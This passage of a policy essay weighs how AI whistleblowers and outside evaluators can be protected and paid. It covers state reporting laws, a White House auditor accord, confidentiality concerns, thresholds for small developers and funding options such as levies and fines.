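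Disclosure can also weaken trust between colleagues. Engineers who expect their messages to reach a newspaper may stop writing down doubts that an investigator would later need. Large rewards could make this worse, because a colleague who asks about a mistake might be collecting evidence for a claim. An employer's loss of trust can also become grounds for dismissal. According to Koch, Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he had been talking too much to outside safety groups.

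These are strong reasons to control where information goes, but they do little to justify keeping it inside the company. LawAI suggests that a government office set up to receive reports could ease fears about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made to that office. Anthropic has given a team from METR employee-like access and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. So the company accepts that outsiders can see secrets without publishing them.

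Deciding what counts as a secret is harder, because a company could call an embarrassing test result commercially sensitive. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow companies to remove material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Someone outside the company should also be able to check what it removed.

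Confidentiality is no reason to deny compensation to an employee who loses their job after reporting to the right official. That employee has lost as much as one who went to the press, and competitors have learned nothing from the report. Employers have a much stronger argument against paying for public leaks, because awards would encourage people to release confidential information where competitors can see it.

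### What reporting rules take off individuals

Three American states have or will soon have laws that move some of the work of disclosure from individuals to companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the duties in New York and California. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

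| Rule | Main duty | Starts | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor and set up internal controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No |

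Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, and in December they agreed to deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also have no deadline for the auditors to finish.

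Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then approve them, or agree to look only where it expects to find no problems. Desai has an interest in strict qualifications because her company sells AI audits, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

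Rules like these can spare an individual the whole burden of a disclosure. If a company reports an incident within 72 hours, no employee has to hire a lawyer, risk their shares or spend months deciding whether to reveal it. If a paid evaluator tests the chatbot in Zulu, an outsider doesn't have to spend 60 unpaid hours doing so and possibly lose their account. Researchers with negative results would benefit if companies had to publish failed safety tests. Grantees would gain almost nothing, because none of the rules stops a company from subpoenaing its critics.

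Insiders are still necessary because a company can file a false report. If it lists three incidents when there were five, an auditor may have no way of knowing, but an engineer who worked on the missing two would. The reporting duty makes that engineer's position somewhat easier, because they can show that the report is untrue instead of having to show that a new kind of danger is serious. California's general whistleblower law should also protect the engineer, because the omission is illegal.

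The disclosures that still depend on whistleblowers after a reporting law passes may be more dangerous to the people who make them. Suppose employees at several companies know ten important facts that the public doesn't, and revealing each one carries a 60 percent chance of a $2 million loss from retaliation. If ten employees each reveal one, their expected losses total $12 million. Now suppose a reporting law makes the companies disclose eight of the facts, but they hide the other two and fight harder to keep them secret. If the chance of retaliation rises to 80 percent, the total falls to $3.2 million, but the expected loss for each of the two remaining whistleblowers rises from $1.2 million to $1.6 million. Reporting laws would therefore reduce the cost of a compensation fund, but whistleblowers would still need one.

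### Small developers

Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A programme of reports, audits and legal advice costing $3 million a year would take 0.6 percent of revenue from a company with sales of $500 million, but 30 percent from one with sales of $10 million. Desai, who would like more auditing, warns that smaller companies won't take part if it is too expensive.

New York, like California, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. California still requires smaller developers of frontier models to report critical incidents.

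Revenue is a convenient threshold because accountants already measure it, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing could train a very capable model and stay below the threshold. Its employees would have fewer official reports to rely on and no required anonymous channel, so they would need protection and compensation more than employees of a company above the threshold.

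A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do or how much computing power went into it. Regulators could also reduce the burden by asking small developers for a short incident report and sending an auditor only if it raised concerns. Regulators would still need to find out about incidents that developers didn't report, which again would often take an insider.

### Who should pay

The developer is the obvious one to pay when it caused the discloser's loss or benefits from the report. It should compensate a dismissed whistleblower who wins a retaliation claim, and it is well placed to reward reports of flaws because it can test them. But it shouldn't be the only judge of what a critic deserves, because it might pay generously for reports of flaws in its code and nothing for evidence that its product harms children.

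Outside evaluation has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also admits that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A developer could meet the second condition by paying for several years in advance, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have some reason to be lenient.

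Fines are a more independent source of money because the company can't choose who receives them, but they are unreliable. According to Grunewald's figures, American export penalties exceed $100 million in some years but are usually far lower. The National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for rewards, suggested to HMRC that 5 percent of the money collected in whistleblower cases should go to the whistleblower office. That would help the office grow with its workload, but it would also give staff a reason to prefer a tip that could bring a large fine to a warning about a danger that broke no law.

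A levy on all large developers would avoid that bias. If companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.01 percent of it into a fund, they would raise $10 million a year. That could compensate five employees who had each lost $2 million, or pay $10,000 each for 1,000 flaw reports. Careful companies would have to contribute as well as careless ones, but they also benefit when someone finds a flaw that their models share. Creating the fund would take a new law, and an independent body would have to run it.

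| Payer | Independence from developers | Reliability | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low, unless a court sets the amount | Good for reports it wants | Flaw reports and retaliation claims |
| Fines | High | Poor | Tips that lead to penalties |
| Levy | High, if an outside body runs the fund | Good once it is law | Whistleblowers and flaws shared by several developers |
| State | Usually high | Depends on budgets | Legal aid and publicly funded research |
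| Philanthropic funders | Varies | Poor, since donors can leave | Grantees and negative results |

The state can pay when nobody has broken a law, and taxpayers are among the people who benefit from safer AI. The state already funds many university researchers, so it could include money for writing up failures in their grants. But a government that depends on an AI company for defence work or economic growth might be slow to help the company's critics.

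Philanthropic funders are the best immediate source of legal support for grantees because they can act without waiting for a new law. They can also add the cost of publication to a grant, much as some charity evaluators already pay charities for taking part in evaluations. But donors may lose interest, and some may own shares in AI companies or have friends who run them. A grantee whose work could embarrass such a company would be safer if a fund with several donors paid the lawyer and its rules prevented any one donor from withdrawing support during a case.
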